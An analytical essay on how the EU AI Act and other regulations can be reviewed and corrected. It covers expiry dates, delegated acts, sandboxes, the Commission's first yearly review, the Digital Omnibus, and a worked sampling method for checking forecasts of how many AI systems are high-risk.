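The date of the review matters too. Reviews typically take place after five years, but in 2022 the British government proposed holding them after two. Gibson and Kenche warn that a review after two years mostly shows how well officials introduced a rule, since its effects may take longer to appear. A premature review can also use up the money for a better one. But waiting five years is a problem for AI rules, because the products can change completely in that time.

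### Expiry dates and outside reviewers

A law with an expiry date lapses unless lawmakers renew it. From 2010, Britain's coalition government set regulations to be reviewed within five years and to expire within seven, so that departments had to examine a regulation before renewing it. The roaming rules show that this can work, since each renewal came with a new forecast and regulators were already collecting the data.

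Automatic expiry can also go badly. In September 2022 the British government proposed that all remaining EU-derived law should expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers decided otherwise. It thought there were about 2,400 such laws, then learned there were closer to 4,000. After protests in Parliament about the workload and the uncertainty, it cut the list of laws due to expire to 600, almost all of them defunct or duplicates. Gibson and Kenche add that lawmakers may extend a popular rule without reviewing it.

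Expiry dates reduce legal certainty more than the other tools do. A company that has paid for a quality management system would not know whether the law will keep requiring one. Expiry dates also help a law's opponents, who need only block its renewal instead of winning a vote to repeal it.

Departments usually review their own rules, and Britain, Australia, the EU and the United States each have a separate body that checks the quality of those reviews. Gibson and Kenche think this arrangement appears to work well, especially if the original assessment had a good monitoring plan. In 2023 Australia also set up a Centre for Evaluation in its Treasury, which can carry out evaluations with departments. Outsiders have less reason to protect a policy, but they still depend on the department for data. In the United States a new president appoints the heads of both the agency and the reviewing office,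 so a reviewer may have a reason to find fault with the previous government's rules. There seems to be no study of whether outside reviews are more accurate.

### Amending powers and flexible start dates

A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law within limits that lawmakers have set. Under the AI Act it can use delegated acts to change the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses, among other things.

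The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if the use falls within one of eight areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection.

The European Parliament and the Council can each veto a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. They can also revoke the power to adopt these acts. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects.

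A delegated act is much faster than a new law, but it gives companies less warning. It also focuses lobbying on the Commission, because Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but not amend it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, widened the Commission's power by letting it limit particular AI Act requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

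A start date that depends on readiness is meant to keep a law from applying before anyone can comply with it. The Commission wanted one for the high-risk rules, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, partly for legal certainty, and told the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

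Lawmakers rejected a start date that depends on readiness, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked. Fixed dates have a poor record, as the two postponements for diagnostic tests showed. But if the date depends on readiness, whoever controls readiness can influence the date. Companies supply many of the experts who write technical standards, so companies that wanted a later start could have slowed the drafting. The Commission's proposal limited this risk by setting a final date that would have applied in any case.

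### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a new product under an authority's supervision. The AI Act provides for national sandboxes, and the 2026 amendments let the Commission's AI Office open one for the whole EU, with priority for smaller firms. The amendments also allow makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI to test them in real conditions outside a sandbox.

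Sandboxes could supply figures that officials lacked in 2021, when most of the estimates for quality management came from one expert at Philips. If 30 companies went through a sandbox and recorded their hours, the Commission would have a far better estimate of the unit cost before the high-risk rules begin. The figures would probably be too low, since companies volunteer and get advice from the supervisor. Supervisors who work closely with a company may also become more sympathetic to it. The Commission expects sandboxes to reveal gaps in the law, but its first yearly review cites no results from them.

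### The first yearly review of the AI Act

The AI Act contains several of these tools, on different timetables:

| What can change | How | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses within the eight areas | Yearly review, then a delegated act | Second review due in 2026 |
| Banned practices | Yearly review, then a new law | Second review due in 2026 |
| The eight areas themselves | Review every four years, then a new law | 2 August 2028 |
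| Compute threshold | Delegated act | None fixed |
| The whole Act | Full evaluation every four years | 2 August 2029 |

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act takes full effect in 2028. The first full evaluation will therefore cover 20 months of experience with the rules for listed high-risk uses, but only 12 months with the rules for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission sent its first yearly review, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), to lawmakers in May 2026. For the review, officials asked national governments whether they wanted changes, ran a public consultation that drew 547 responses, and examined 3,791 incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

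Officials sorted the incidents by whether and how the AI Act applied to them. Almost half, such as copyright disputes, fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 10% concerned products like medical devices and self-driving cars. The officials studied around 30%, about 1,100 incidents, in detail. About two thirds of those related to the Act's bans and one third to its high-risk areas.

They found one clear gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. An existing ban on manipulative AI did not apply, because these systems don't manipulate the victim into doing anything.

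The Commission proposed no change to the high-risk list. It put several uses under observation, including chatbots that offer emotional support, software that screens tenants, AI in debt collection, and political deepfakes. The chatbots will be hard to fit into any of the eight areas, so regulating them as high-risk may require adding a new area, which the Commission does not have to consider until August 2028.

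The evidence for "no change" is weak. Officials counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, and about a fifth of respondents asked for additions or extensions. The database consists mostly of media reports from around the world, with short, unverified summaries, so the Commission avoided giving exact proportions. Most national governments said it was too early to judge, which was fair because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and their guidelines were unfinished. Such a review can find missing categories, but it can't yet test forecasts of cost or scope.

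Lawmakers closed the gap quickly. The 2026 amendments ban putting systems on the market if they are intended to make such images, or if they foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The yearly review had little to do with this, because Parliament and the Council reached their deal in early May, about two weeks before the review appeared. Only a new law can change the bans, and one happened to be under negotiation at the time.

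### Eight months on a reasoning test

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by having players work out how unfamiliar puzzle environments function. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup.

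The Commission published its first yearly review ten months after its consultation closed. If it had collected evidence in March 2026 and again taken ten months, its report would appear in January 2027. A delegated act adopted the same day would normally take effect in April 2027, five months after a model reached 79%.

This delay may be acceptable for the high-risk list. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list because of its effect on applicants, and it stays there whether the model behind it scores 1% or 79%. A better model affects what belongs on the list when it makes a new harmful use practical, and companies usually take time to turn a new ability into a product.

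The delay is more serious for general-purpose models, whose risks depend on what they can do. The yearly review does not cover the compute threshold, which has no set review date although it is probably the number in the Act that will become outdated fastest. The Commission can act sooner on these models by amending the threshold or placing a single model in the strictest group. Uuk also mentions the code of practice, which can update what regulators expect of companies without amending the law, though critics question whether a voluntary code can be relied on so heavily.

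The Commission's method is also slow because officials set aside incidents that involved a risk but no harm, and limited the analysis to damage that had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur. This is a sensible way to keep speculation out of the law, but a jump in ability from 1% to 79% would not appear in such a review until somebody had used that ability to do harm and a newspaper had reported it.

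### Amending digital laws without an impact assessment

The quickest correction so far was the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed without a full impact assessment. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains that the amendments were technical and left "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". A staff paper instead described the expected effects and estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million.

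Lawmakers soon replaced the proposal's flexible start date with fixed dates, added a ban on sexual deepfakes, and moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the EU's separate machinery law. The published savings estimates are for the original proposal, so they don't cover the law that companies must now follow.

The forecast savings are also hard to reconcile with the 2021 forecast, which put the yearly cost of meeting the high-risk requirements at €100 million to €500 million. The savings are nearly as large as that whole cost, yet the amendments left the requirements largely in place. The two figures cover different duties and perhaps different periods, so they do not contradict each other, but they cannot be combined to estimate what the Act will cost now.

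In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. An impact assessment could have tested this by comparing a delay with a permanent reduction in the requirements.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined the same practice in the first omnibus package, on companies' sustainability duties, and in proposals on migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had skipped the impact assessment and the public consultation for all three because the matter was urgent.

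The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) concluded that the Commission's shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission's rules did not define urgency, so it could justify urgency with anything from farmers' protests to its own changing priorities. It kept poor records of who had approved the exceptions and why. For the sustainability package, its departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft.

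In its reply, the Commission promised to record and explain every exception. In April 2026 it published a list of circumstances that can make a proposal urgent, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The organisations that had complained considered that wording far too vague. They also pointed out that the commissioner for simplification decides on the exceptions and may be responsible for the proposal that needs one. The Ombudsman closed the cases in June 2026, still not satisfied that the Commission's plans were concrete enough, and will watch how it applies them.

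The findings do not cover the Digital Omnibus, for which the Commission gave a different reason. They are still relevant because in both cases lawmakers vote without a comparison of the options, and nobody has a proper forecast to check afterwards.

Some rules are urgent enough to pass without an impact assessment. Few people would have wanted the ban on sexual deepfakes to wait a year for one. Australia has a reasonable rule for such cases: a government department that regulates without an adequate assessment must review the regulation afterwards, in some cases within two years. If the two-year limit applied to the AI amendments, their review would be due by July 2028.

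### A worked example: how many systems are high-risk

In 2021 officials forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Here is how they could have published that forecast so that someone would have to check it:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 5–15% of AI systems sold or used in the EU are high-risk |
| Data source | A random sample of 1,000 systems, classified by researchers independent of the AI Office and of industry |
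| Checking dates | Autumn 2027, before the rules apply, and autumn 2028 |
| Trigger | The whole margin of error lies outside 5–15% |
| Action | New cost and staffing estimates within six months, and a review of the uses responsible |

The EU's database of high-risk systems can't be used to calculate this share, because it leaves out most other AI systems. It will also miss many high-risk systems in the first years, because those already on the market when the rules take effect don't have to comply until their design changes significantly.

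A sample avoids both problems. If researchers find that 18% of 1,000 systems are high-risk, the standard error is the square root of 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points. The true share very probably lies within two standard errors, between 15.6% and 20.4%. That whole range is above the forecast, so the trigger applies. With appliedAI's 106 systems, the margin around 18% would be more than seven points either way, too wide to show whether the true share was above the forecast.

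Unclear cases can be a bigger problem than a small sample, since appliedAI could not decide whether 40% of its systems were high-risk. The researchers should report these cases separately and count them as not high-risk when testing the upper limit, so that confusion about the law can't set off the trigger. They also need final guidelines on classification, but the Commission's were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

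The survey should also ask for prices, because officials multiplied the forecast share by the value of the market. Suppose 150 high-risk systems cost €300,000 each and 850 other systems cost €100,000 each. High-risk systems would make up 15% of all systems, as forecast, but €45 million of the €130 million market, or 35%. The forecast cost would then be less than half of what it should be.

Using the Commission's own unit cost, the total cost at 18% would still be within its published range, so companies' costs would give no reason to change the law. Supervisors would have almost twice as many systems to oversee as at 10%, so they would mainly need more staff.

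The trigger shouldn't remove any use from the list automatically. The Act allows removal only when a use has become less risky, and being common doesn't make a use less risky. A result below 5% would need a different response. Companies can declare a system in a listed use exempt, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Authorities could check whether a sample of these declarations is honest. The companies must still register their exempt systems in a simplified form. The Commission had proposed abolishing that registration, which would have removed the easiest way to find these systems.

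If two researchers each spent four hours on every system at €50 an hour, classification would cost €400,000 per survey, plus the cost of finding the systems. This is cheap compared with a law that may cost companies hundreds of millions of euros a year.

### Objections

Critics can reply that companies prefer a stable mediocre rule to a better one that keeps changing. Many makers of diagnostic tests waited for the next postponement instead of applying for a certificate, which supports this view. A trigger announced years in advance is less harmful than a surprise omnibus, but companies would still have to prepare for two outcomes. This is a good reason to let triggers start a new estimate or a review, and to leave changes in duties to a slower procedure.

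A more serious problem is that measurable effects tend to be costs. Hours of paperwork are easier to count than cases of discrimination that a law prevented. If only the cost forecasts have triggers, every correction will push towards less protection. Wiener and Ribeiro write that American reviews have mostly sought savings, and the Obama White House advertised the results as $28 billion saved over five years. Wiener and Ribeiro want reviews to cover benefits and side effects as well. For the high-risk rules, that would mean measuring something like the error rate of recruitment software for different groups of applicants, before and after December 2027. The first measurement has to be made within the next year, because it will be impossible afterwards.

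Gibson and Kenche note that a good decision can turn out badly, and that a rule that was not worth introducing may still be worth keeping, because companies have already paid to adapt and removing it would cost them again. A missed forecast is therefore a reason to review a rule, but by itself it is weak evidence about whether to repeal it.

The British record raises the most practical doubt about triggers, because a government that ignores a legal duty to review its regulations may ignore a trigger as well. Australia's success suggests that publicity and a senior politician's attention help more than the duty itself, though its system covers fewer rules. The AI Act's yearly review at least has a named author and two institutions to receive it. The second review is due by the end of this month.
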